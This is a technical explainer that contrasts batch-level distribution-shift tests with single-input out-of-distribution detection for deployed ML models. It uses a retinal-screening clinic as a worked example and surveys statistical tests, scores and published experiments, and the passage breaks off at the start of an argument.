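# Detecting a shift in a batch of inputs versus detecting a single out-of-distribution input

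## Two questions about the inputs a deployed model receives

Batch-level shift detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both check the inputs that a deployed machine-learning model receives. Developers validate a model on one dataset, and the accuracy they measure is a guide to later performance only while later inputs resemble that dataset. Batch-level shift detection compares a set of recent inputs with the validation data and gives one verdict on the whole set, while OOD detection judges each input separately. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, divide the available methods in the same way. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a page in the manual of a software library for examining datasets, describes both kinds of detection as necessary and neither as sufficient alone.

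Many products come with no monitoring plan of any kind. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9 percent of the AI-based healthcare tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

### An eye-screening model

Suppose a clinic uses a model to grade photographs of the retina for signs of disease, and patients with a high grade go on to a specialist. The developers validated the model on 10,000 photographs from several hospitals. Nine in ten came from a current camera, and one in ten from an older camera whose pictures are slightly less sharp. The clinic sends the model 2,000 photographs a month.

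A staff member uploads a photograph of a referral letter by mistake. The model can only output one of its disease grades, so it returns one, perhaps with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and found that it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91 percent.

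Later in the year, the clinic takes over screening for a district where most sites still have the older camera. For one month, 1,600 of the 2,000 photographs come from that camera. Each of these is a usable picture of a retina, and the validation data included a thousand like it. But if the model is less accurate on the older camera's softer pictures, its accuracy for the month drops below the figure the developers reported.

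The letter and the camera are invented examples, but the camera closely resembles a published case. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, a review of AI in eye medicine, lists differences in equipment among the reasons a model may generalize badly. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) worked with 130,486 retinal photographs and trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The model chose the correct grade out of five for 89 percent of the excellent-quality photographs and 84 percent of the adequate-quality ones. If a clinic went from a mixture of the two to only adequate photographs, the model would become less accurate there even though no single photograph was unusual.

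### Distributions, reference data and batches

A distribution specifies which inputs can occur and how often each kind occurs. P denotes the distribution that the validation data came from. In the example, 10 percent of inputs under P come from the older camera and none are referral letters. Nobody can write down P for inputs as complicated as retinal photographs, so monitoring relies on reference data, which are inputs the developers know came from P.

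A batch, or window, is a set of recent inputs that a monitor evaluates together. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a design for systems that respond automatically to changes in their data, defines it as the latest n inputs. It compares the embeddings of these inputs with those of a second window that represents normal conditions. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a neural network converts its inputs into. The batch size is a choice, and Almansour and Tonguz tried batches of 16, 32 and 64 images.

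The distribution Q that the batch is drawn from can differ from P in several ways. X denotes an input and Y its correct answer.

- Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X while the correct answer to any given input stays the same, as when a clinic changes cameras.
- Label shift is a change in how often each answer Y is correct, while the inputs that belong to each answer look as they did before. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which rises and falls with the seasons.
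- Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the correct answer to the same input, for instance after a new medical guideline.
- Subgroup shift is a change in how often known kinds of input occur, with no new kind appearing. The month of older-camera pictures is a subgroup shift, and a covariate shift as well.

Pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of X, so a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect it, whether it judges them singly or in batches. The test Dolin and colleagues propose for it needs the correct answers to recent cases, which in a hospital often arrive late, cost money to obtain or never arrive. Label shift is easier to detect because a change in the mix of diseases normally changes the mix of images too.

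### The batch question

Given reference inputs from P and a batch from Q, is Q the same distribution as P? Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an influential comparison of methods for detecting shift, state the question as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q  
H₁: P ≠ Q

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that nothing has changed. A two-sample test computes a single number that measures how different the two sets of data look, and rejects H₀ when that number passes a critical value.

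The camera example shows what the other terms mean. Suppose, for the moment, that the clinic records which camera took each picture and looks at a batch of 100. If nothing has changed, about ten pictures should come from the older camera. Eighteen do. Chance alone would produce eighteen or more in about one batch in a hundred, so the p-value is 0.01: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.)

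Suppose the clinic raises an alarm whenever a batch contains sixteen or more older-camera pictures. If nothing has changed, about 4 percent of batches will reach sixteen, which is the rule's false-alarm rate. If the older camera's true share has doubled to 20 percent, about 87 percent of batches will reach sixteen, which is the rule's power against that change. A test's power rises with the size of the change and, usually, with the size of the batch.

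Koch and colleagues measure the test's power and false-alarm rate by running it repeatedly on fresh sets of images. To measure power, they draw one set from each distribution and calculate the share of runs in which the test detects a shift. They measure the false-alarm rate, which they aim to hold at 5 percent, in the same way but draw both sets from the original distribution.

Counting cameras works only if somebody recorded which camera took each image and thought the camera might be a problem. Koch and colleagues point out that often nobody has measured or identified the attributes that matter. Practical batch tests therefore compare the images themselves, or numbers computed from them.

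Rejecting H₀ shows that the two distributions differ, but not which inputs are responsible. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot determine whether a given input is in or out of distribution, although one of their methods can show a person the inputs most typical of the change.

### The per-input question

OOD detection starts from a single new input x. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the formal version:

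H₀: x came from P  
H₁: x came from some other distribution Q, belonging to a family of alternatives

The family is there because nobody knows in advance what the foreign input will be. It might be a letter, a chest X-ray or a picture of somebody's lunch. There is also no second set of data to compare with the reference data, only x. (A single input is formally a batch of size one, but a batch that small gives a two-sample test very little to work with.)

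Detectors compute a score meant to express how unusual x is and flag x when the score reaches a threshold. An ideal score would flag the inputs that Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define as anomalous in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, which are those whose probability density under the distribution of normal inputs is at or below a threshold chosen so that such inputs are rare in normal operation. By this definition, the referral letter is an anomaly. A picture from the older camera is not, because one in ten reference pictures is of the same kind, and this holds however many such pictures arrive in the same month.

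The threshold for detecting a single out-of-distribution input sets the false-alarm rate per input. If the clinic sets the threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary retinal photographs exceed it, a month of 2,000 ordinary photographs produces about twenty false flags. A batch test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, run once a month, produces one false alarm in twenty months on average. The per-input detector has the lower percentage but produces about four hundred times as many false alarms, so a false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per input or per batch.

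Every threshold trades missed detections against false alarms, so researchers usually report a measure that does not depend on one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random foreign input scores as more unusual than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is less suitable when one class is far more common than the other, as in the clinic, where there is perhaps one stray letter among thousands of retinas.

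Almansour and Tonguz had to use different measures for the two families of methods. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and used photographs from other collections as the shifted data. For the batch tests, they report the share of shifted batches in which the test found a significant difference, which is an estimate of power. For the per-input detectors, they report AUROC. In their main comparison, six scoring methods reached between 0.71 and 0.77, meaning that a shifted image scored higher than an ordinary one roughly three times in four. They conclude that batch tests generally detect better and per-input scores respond faster. That is fair practical advice, but the two measures can't be converted directly into each other, because the detection rate is calculated over batches and AUROC over pairs of images.

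### What an alarm is good for

A batch alarm concerns the model's recent inputs as a whole and doesn't identify any particular input, so the natural response is to investigate. Koch and colleagues describe how the maker of an eye-screening product might do this under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer first looks for the cause, such as a change in the patients or the equipment. It then works out whether clinics are using the product outside its intended purpose and whether its performance could have dropped, and takes corrective action only if the findings call for it. Software companies have similar options. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists investigation, repairs to the data pipeline and retraining. In a serious case, the operator may withdraw the model.

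Finding the cause of a shift is often harder than detecting it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners detect shifts easily but struggle to tell technical failures from harmless changes. Some of them ask business analysts, who know, for example, that a marketing campaign has just begun. One practitioner traced a shift in a model's predictions to an outage in another system that the model depended on.

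A per-input alarm supports a narrower and quicker action, holding back that one input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of a food classifier that should turn away selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets something it has never seen. The decision to hold back an input has to come before anyone acts on the model's output.

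Swapping the two responses would serve the clinic poorly. Retraining the model because of one referral letter would be unnecessary, since someone only has to upload the right picture. A monthly batch test wouldn't help much with the letter either, because the patient would have had a meaningless result for weeks by the time it ran. Holding back the older-camera pictures one by one would send 1,600 usable photographs for manual review, and the clinic might still not realize that the published accuracy figure no longer applied to its patients. It needs to measure the model's accuracy on older-camera pictures.

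### Where the two lines of work come from

Both problems are much older than machine learning, and the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth worked on both in the 1880s. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), Edgeworth introduced the English word "significant" into statistical testing in an 1885 paper on whether a difference between two averages is accidental. In 1887 he published an article on rejecting "discordant observations", single measurements that do not seem to belong with the rest.

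Two-sample testing grew out of the problem of comparing averages. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces it to a 1908 paper by William Gosset, a brewery statistician who published as Student. From the 1930s, statisticians could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare whole distributions. The study of discordant observations, those that don't fit the rest of the data, became outlier detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed the per-input problem for modern neural networks in 2016, and Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017.

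### Sorting out the vocabulary

"Drift" usually means a shift that appears over time, and "drift detection" usually means detecting a shift in a batch of inputs. DataEval describes drift detection as population-level and OOD detection as instance-level. Almansour and Tonguz call the same two tasks "window-level" and "sample-level", and *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts window-based with single-instance methods.

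The word "sample" causes the most confusion. To a statistician, a sample is a set of observations, so a two-sample test compares two sets. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for a single item. Rabanser and colleagues use it in both senses in one paper. Jaziri and colleagues describe OOD detection as a "single-sample hypothesis test", meaning a test on one input rather than on one set of observations. Calling the set a "batch" and the single item an "input" avoids the confusion.

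*Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) notes that statisticians traditionally call a single unusual input an "outlier", while machine-learning researchers call it an "anomaly". Some writers draw finer distinctions, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with a distribution of cats. In their example, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed is an outlier and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They add that the detection methods are essentially the same for all three. They also recognize group anomalies, which are sets of related items that are unusual together even though each may look normal alone. Including these brings anomaly detection close to the question of whether a batch has shifted.

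"Out-of-distribution" can describe any input foreign to the reference distribution, but in the narrower sense that Yang and colleagues describe as the mainstream in research on classifiers, it covers only inputs from classes absent from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector of this narrower kind, counts an image of a known class as in-distribution even if lighting, style or quality has changed, on the grounds that the classifier ought to cope with such changes. A detector built to that standard should let through a retinal photograph from a camera the developers had never seen. The distinction may also help explain the modest AUROC values that Almansour and Tonguz report. They kept only classes common to their collections of aerial photographs, so their shifted images contained no new classes, and scores designed mainly to find new classes may have had little to detect.

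## Testing whether a batch comes from a different distribution

Two-sample tests have little power when each input contains many numbers and the batch is small. A retinal photograph, for example, consists of millions of numbers, and a batch may hold only a hundred photographs. Most batch monitoring therefore has three steps. First, the software reduces every input in the batch and the reference data to a short list of numbers. It then computes a statistic that measures how much the batch's lists differ from the reference lists. Finally, it converts the statistic into a p-value and raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

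### Reducing each input to a few numbers

Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways to reduce each input to a short list of numbers. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the data vary most. A sparse random projection multiplies each input by a random matrix that contains many zeros. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and the compressed version serves as the short list. In their experiments, each of these methods produced 32 numbers per image.

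Using a classifier already in service to reduce the inputs takes less work. Its softmax outputs are one number per class, all positive and adding up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. The clinic's model, with five grades, would give five numbers per photograph. Black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, compares these outputs between the batch and the reference data. It requires no knowledge of the model beyond its outputs.

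Their justification covers label shift. If only the mix of true classes has changed, the share of inputs that the model assigns to class j is

Q(predicted class j) = Σᵢ P(predicted class j | true class i) × Q(true class i)

The conditional probabilities form the model's confusion matrix, which developers can estimate from validation data. If the matrix is invertible, two different mixes of true classes can't produce the same mix of predictions, so every label shift changes the distribution of outputs. No such proof exists for other kinds of shift, such as a new camera, which may or may not change the outputs.

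The reference inputs should not come from the model's training set. Networks tend to be more confident on their training inputs than on new ones, and a test could flag that difference as a shift. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their dimensionality reductions on training images, then compared the test images with a separate validation set.

### Three ways to compare the sets

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one number at a time. Let F(v) be the share of reference inputs whose number is at most v, and G(v) the same share in the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

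D = maxᵥ |F(v) − G(v)|

Suppose the output for "no disease" is 0.6 or less for 30 percent of the reference photographs and 45 percent of the photographs in a batch. The gap at 0.6 is 0.15, and D is the largest such gap at any output value.

With five outputs, the clinic runs five KS tests, and each one could raise a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the level α by the number of tests K:

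raise an alarm if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K

For the clinic, α/K is 0.05/5, or 0.01. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5 percent however the outputs depend on one another. The stricter threshold makes the test somewhat less powerful. With 10,000 reference photographs, D has to exceed roughly 0.5 in a batch of 10, 0.16 in a batch of 100 and 0.05 in a batch of 1,000. If the largest gap were 0.15, only the batch of 1,000 would trigger an alarm.

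Testing each measurement separately can't detect a change in how the measurements relate to each other. For example, suppose two measurements are each high for half of all inputs. In the reference data they are always high together, but in the batch one is high exactly when the other is low. Each measurement on its own still has the same distribution in the batch as in the reference data.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it through a family of functions f, as the largest difference that any of them shows between its averages under the two distributions:

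MMD = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)

The family has to be rich enough to distinguish any two distributions, yet restricted enough for a limited amount of data to give a good estimate. Their choice of family lets them calculate the maximum with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. If x stands for reference inputs and y for batch inputs, the estimate is

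MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x, x′ and y, y′ are pairs of different inputs from the same set. The formula subtracts the similarity between the sets from the similarity within them. Take reference values of 0 and 1, batch values of 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The pair within each set has a similarity of 0.368 and the four pairs across the sets average 0.101, so MMD² is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.53. When P and Q are the same, the estimate averages zero and is sometimes negative.

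The kernel determines which changes MMD can detect. With the kernel above, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. A polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails. Calculating MMD involves every pair of inputs, so doubling the data quadruples the computation.

The domain-classifier test turns the comparison into a prediction problem. The operator splits both sets in half, trains a classifier on one half to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs, and counts its correct answers on the other half. If P = Q and the sets are of equal size, the classifier can only guess, and the count among N held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution:

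number correct ~ Binomial(N, 0.5)

With 100 inputs in each set, the classifier trains on 100 of the inputs and is tested on the other 100, and 61 correct answers are enough to raise an alarm at the 5 percent level. With ten in each set, it trains on only ten and must get nine of the other ten right to raise an alarm.

### The permutation test

An MMD² of 0.53 is hard to interpret without knowing what values occur when the distribution has not changed. The permutation test estimates those values by reshuffling the available data.

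Suppose three reference photographs have sharpness scores of 7, 8 and 9, and three photographs in the batch score 3, 4 and 6. The two averages differ by 3.7. If nothing has changed, any three of the six scores could equally well have been the batch. There are 20 ways to pick three scores out of six. Only the actual split and its reverse give a difference this large in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With three inputs in each set, this statistic can never give a lower p-value, because the example already separates the sets completely. With four in each set, there are 70 possible splits and the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

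The argument rests on exchangeability. Inputs are exchangeable if every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. Under the null hypothesis, the batch and the reference data together are exchangeable, so each of the 20 splits had the same chance of being the actual one. The chance that the actual split ranks among the most extreme 5 percent is then at most 5 percent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the general result, that for exchangeable data

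Probability(p ≤ τ) ≤ τ for every τ between 0 and 1

The proof holds for any statistic and any number of inputs. It doesn't require knowing P or relying on an approximation that is accurate only for large batches, so statisticians call the test exact.

The false-alarm rate can be lower than the chosen level. For example, a 5 percent test that compares three scores with three others never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is zero. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, describe a correction that decides borderline cases at random. This brings the rate to exactly 5 percent, but two people who analyze the same data may then reach different conclusions.

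A batch of 100 and a reference set of 10,000 allow far too many splits to list. Software therefore draws M random reshuffles and calculates

p = (1 + number of reshuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the actual one) / (1 + M)

The added 1 stands for the actual arrangement. Without it, the p-value can be zero, which Hemerik and Goeman warn is especially dangerous in combination with a Bonferroni correction. For example, if each of the 784 pixels of a small image is tested with 99 reshuffles and nothing has changed, each pixel's actual statistic still has about a 1 percent chance of exceeding all 99 others, which gives a p-value of zero and a false alarm. The correction allows only a 0.006 percent chance per pixel, and a typical batch produces about eight false alarms. With the added 1, no p-value from 99 reshuffles can fall below 0.01, and the operator needs about 15,700 reshuffles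 per pixel before an alarm is possible.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A guaranteed false-alarm rate does not guarantee any level of power. Gretton and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of inputs, no test can guarantee power against every possible change. In a version of their example, somebody draws 10,000 photographs from P, stores them, and then picks every new input at random from the store. The new distribution is very different from P because only those 10,000 photographs can occur. But about 61 percent of batches of 100 contain no repeats, and such a batch looks exactly like 100 fresh draws from P. A larger store makes the change even harder to detect.

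For any fixed change in distribution, the power of an MMD test approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. With a batch of fixed size, however, a high p-value is not evidence that the distributions match. An operator who wants such evidence needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least some stated margin. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests from MMD and related measures.

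Power also falls as the lists of numbers get longer. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that earlier experiments suggested otherwise because of the changes researchers chose to simulate. Gretton and colleagues had moved the mean of a normal distribution by 1 in every coordinate and found that extra coordinates barely reduced power, but each extra coordinate also made the change bigger. Reddi and colleagues propose holding constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Moving the mean by 1 in a single coordinate gives a divergence of 0.5 however many other coordinates there are, while moving it by 1 in each of 100 coordinates gives a divergence of 50. When they held the divergence constant, the power of MMD fell with dimension for every kernel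 width they tried.

Unchanged coordinates make a shift harder to detect from the distances between inputs. Suppose each input has one coordinate, and its mean moves by 1. The average squared distance is 2 between two reference inputs and 3 between a reference input and a shifted one. With 999 more coordinates that haven't changed, the averages become 2,000 and 2,001, while the squared distance typically varies by about 90 from pair to pair.

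Reducing the inputs helps with this problem, but it can also hide a change, because many different inputs map to the same short list. Rabanser and colleagues say that such cases are trivial to construct, though they expect them to be very rare when nobody is trying to cause them, and they don't offer their method as a defense against attackers. In the clinic, patients with an eye disease that the model never learned to grade might get "no disease" with the usual confidence. A test on the outputs would then detect no change, even though the model was missing the disease.

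The false-alarm rate holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, and that assumption fails when neighboring inputs resemble each other. All the two-sample tests that Dolin and colleagues list for clinical monitoring assume independent inputs. The clinic's rule, an alarm at 16 or more older-camera pictures in a batch of 100, has a false-alarm rate of 4 percent if the pictures are independent. But suppose that sites upload their pictures in blocks of 20, and that each block has a 10 percent chance of coming from a site with the older camera. The long-run share of older-camera pictures is still 10 percent, but a single such block now triggers the alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises to 41 percent, the chance of at least one such block among five. Shuffling single pictures in a permutation test wouldn't help, because it breaks up the blocks. The operator could shuffle whole blocks instead, but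 a batch of 100 then counts as only five observations.

Nor can anybody confirm from the data that the assumption holds. *DOMIC* (2026), a method for detecting changes in how variables depend on each other, includes exact permutation tests that can reveal a departure from exchangeability. It also contains a proof that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single record. Rabanser and colleagues leave streams of correlated inputs as an open problem. (Running the test again every month adds a separate source of false alarms.)

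### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

Rabanser and colleagues compared combinations of reductions and tests on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles). They simulated ten kinds of shift and in most cases altered 10, 50 or 100 percent of the relevant images. Three shifts added noise of different strengths, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images by different amounts. One used adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to mislead the classifier, and one removed images of a single class. The last two combined altered images with a change in the mix of classes. The batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and the significance level was 0.05. They repeated everything on five random splits of the data, and ran MMD only on batches of up to 1,000 images because it requires a lot of computation.

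The table gives the share of shifts that six of the combinations detected, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| Test | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS with Bonferroni, softmax outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS with Bonferroni, raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chi-squared test, predicted classes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
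| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| MMD, raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |

Black-box shift detection with softmax outputs was the best method overall, even though most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts. With 100 inputs, it detected more than twice as many shifts as the chi-squared test, which compares only how often the model predicts each class, so much of the useful information is in the model's confidence. The domain classifier performed badly on small batches, as expected, because it has to use half of each batch for training. The researchers were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the Bonferroni correction.

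These averages conceal large differences. For KS tests on softmax outputs, the detection rate depended heavily on the share of images altered:

| Share of images altered | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50 percent | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100 percent | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit the 10 percent case better. The kind of shift mattered even more. When a batch contained only zeros, some of them altered, the test detected the shift every time from 20 inputs upward. When images of one class were missing, it detected the shift in 7 percent of runs at 100 inputs, 40 percent at 1,000 and 70 percent at 10,000. It detected the weakest noise in only 10 percent of runs even at 10,000 inputs, hardly more than the 5 percent expected by chance. Judging by the design,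 each figure comes from about thirty runs (two collections, three shares and five splits), so small differences between them mean little.

A real shift can be harmless. In one experiment, researchers used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They took the angles from 0 to 175 degrees as reference data and those from 180 to 355 degrees as the batch. The test detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. When the researchers mixed the angles at random, the test correctly found no shift.

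In the other case, the test found an accidental shift between MNIST's training and test images, a fixed split that users generally treat as random. Many of the images that the domain classifier picked out as most typical of the shift were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centered. A KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers judged this shift harmless too. They checked for harm by obtaining correct labels for the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the batch and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

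None of this shows whether a single image is out of distribution, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to find the images responsible for an alarm by looking for those whose removal would raise the p-value most, and called the results "unremarkable". They write that when only one new input is available, the problem becomes anomaly detection.

### What later work has changed

Later methods need fewer inputs and less computing time. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid the two-sample comparison. They set ten thresholds on the model's confidence and use the reference data to calculate a lower bound on the share of ordinary inputs that exceed each threshold. For every new batch, the detector measures how far the actual shares fall below these bounds and applies a t-test to the average shortfall. The detector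 stores only the thresholds and bounds, so checking a batch takes about half a millisecond regardless of the size of the reference set. In a simulation with a million reference inputs, KS tests on softmax outputs took 95 seconds.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report AUROC, calculated over whole batches instead of single inputs. With ResNet50, a standard network, their method reached 0.78 for batches of 10 and 0.95 for batches of 50, compared with 0.61 and 0.87 for KS tests on softmax outputs. For batches of 1,000, both reached 1.00. On ImageNet-O, which contains natural photographs from outside the distribution, KS tests on the network's embeddings did better than the new method, reaching 0.85 for batches of 10 compared with 0.61.

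The design counts only drops in confidence, so it doesn't detect a shift that makes the model more confident. The t-test also treats the results at the ten thresholds as independent observations, although they come from the same inputs, so it lacks the permutation test's exact guarantee.

Other work has improved MMD itself. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines several kernels to make the test less dependent on the choice of kernel. The kernel can also be learned from part of the data. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes domain-classifier tests as essentially a special case of this approach and reports that the more general learned kernels tend to work better. Like domain classifiers, learned kernels are weak in small batches, because a kernel fitted to too few inputs picks up accidental differences. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee, 2025)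 changes the statistic so that in large batches it follows a standard normal distribution when nothing has changed. The test then needs no reshuffling and loses only a little power, but its false-alarm rate becomes approximate.

For batches of fewer than 100 inputs, *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favors Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2023. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the original model on its training data but disagree with it on the batch. If the batch resembles the training data, these aims conflict, and the classifiers disagree with the model on few of the batch's inputs. If they disagree on many, this suggests that the batch has shifted into a region where the training data don't determine what the model should predict.

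Researchers now also test their methods on shifts that nobody simulated. CIFAR-10.1 is a separately collected set of images meant to match CIFAR-10, but classifiers are consistently less accurate on it. According to *AutoSciDACT* (2025), a system for finding anomalies in scientific data, earlier two-sample tests found strong evidence of a shift between the two sets. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) uses the same pair to evaluate a new kernel test. Unlike the unintended shift in MNIST, this one came with a real loss of accuracy.

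In Almansour and Tonguz's experiments with aerial photographs, one classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent on a new collection. A Cramér–von Mises test reliably detected that shift with only 16 images. This test adds up squared gaps between the two cumulative curves, whereas the KS test takes the largest gap. A test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger batches. Almansour and Tonguz distinguish the time it takes to compute a result from the time it takes to fill the batch, and they measured only the computing time because the filling time depends on how fast inputs arrive. A clinic with 2,000 photographs a month would fill a batch of 100 in a day and a half and a batch of 1,000 in about two weeks.

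## Judging a single input

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for judging a single input, such as the referral letter. Most come from the classifier already in use, and others come from a separate model that estimates how probable each input is.

### The main scores

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

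pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed uses only the largest probability. Written so that a higher value means a more unusual input, it is

maximum softmax score = −maxₖ pₖ(x)

The energy score uses all the logits:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they lose the overall level. Suppose the clinic's model gives an ordinary photograph the logits 8, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and gives the letter 3, −3, −4, −5 and −5. Each of the letter's logits is 5 lower, the differences are the same, and both images get a top probability of 0.996. Their energies are −8.0 and −3.0, so the energy score can tell them apart. (Nothing guarantees that a foreign input will have low logits, of course.)

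The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, z(x), which are the numbers in its last layer before the logits. The developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within a class. The score is

Mahalanobis score = min over c of (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to how much the features ordinarily vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 0.5. An input that is 2 away from the average in only the first feature scores 1, while an input that is 2 away in only the second scores 16.

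A classifier learns whatever helps it separate its own classes, which may have little to do with what makes an input foreign. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, discuss a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, the model can do well by recognizing water, and it may then confidently label a boat as a waterbird. In their experiments, scores based on the model's outputs got worse as the link between background and label strengthened, and sometimes did no better than chance. The Mahalanobis score was steadier but often poor. They point out that foreign inputs commonly share a background with familiar ones, as when a factory's defective products appear against the same background as its good ones.

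The likelihood score avoids the classifier. A generative model, trained on ordinary inputs, provides an estimate p_θ(x) of their probability density, and the score is

likelihood score = −log p_θ(x)

This has failed in some very strange ways in practice, even though it appears to directly apply the definition of an anomaly as an input of low density.

### Thresholds and performance measures

To set a threshold, the clinic scores ordinary photographs that were not used for training. If it has 1,000 of them and accepts a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, it puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score.

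The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, including many that no clinic would use, so researchers often also report the false-positive rate at 95 percent true-positive rate, or FPR95. The name is confusing because a "positive" here is an input that the detector accepts as ordinary. FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95 percent of ordinary inputs and raises false alarms on the other 5 percent. Lower values are better.

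A detector can have a fairly good AUROC but a poor FPR95. Suppose the scores of ordinary and foreign inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector misses 43 percent of foreign inputs, and at 1 percent it misses 70 percent.

Published figures are often worse than that. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with four scores computed from logits, including maximum softmax and energy. The average FPR95 was over 60 percent. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and is 96 percent accurate on in-distribution data. On sentence pairs from two other collections, the FPR95 was above 95 percent for one and above 92 percent for the other. Flagging 5 percent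 of all inputs at random would give an FPR95 of 95 percent.

### Why one input cannot refute P

Better engineering might improve these figures, but part of the difficulty would remain even if somebody knew P exactly. The argument runs as follows.

1. The detector has one input, x, and at best complete knowledge of P.
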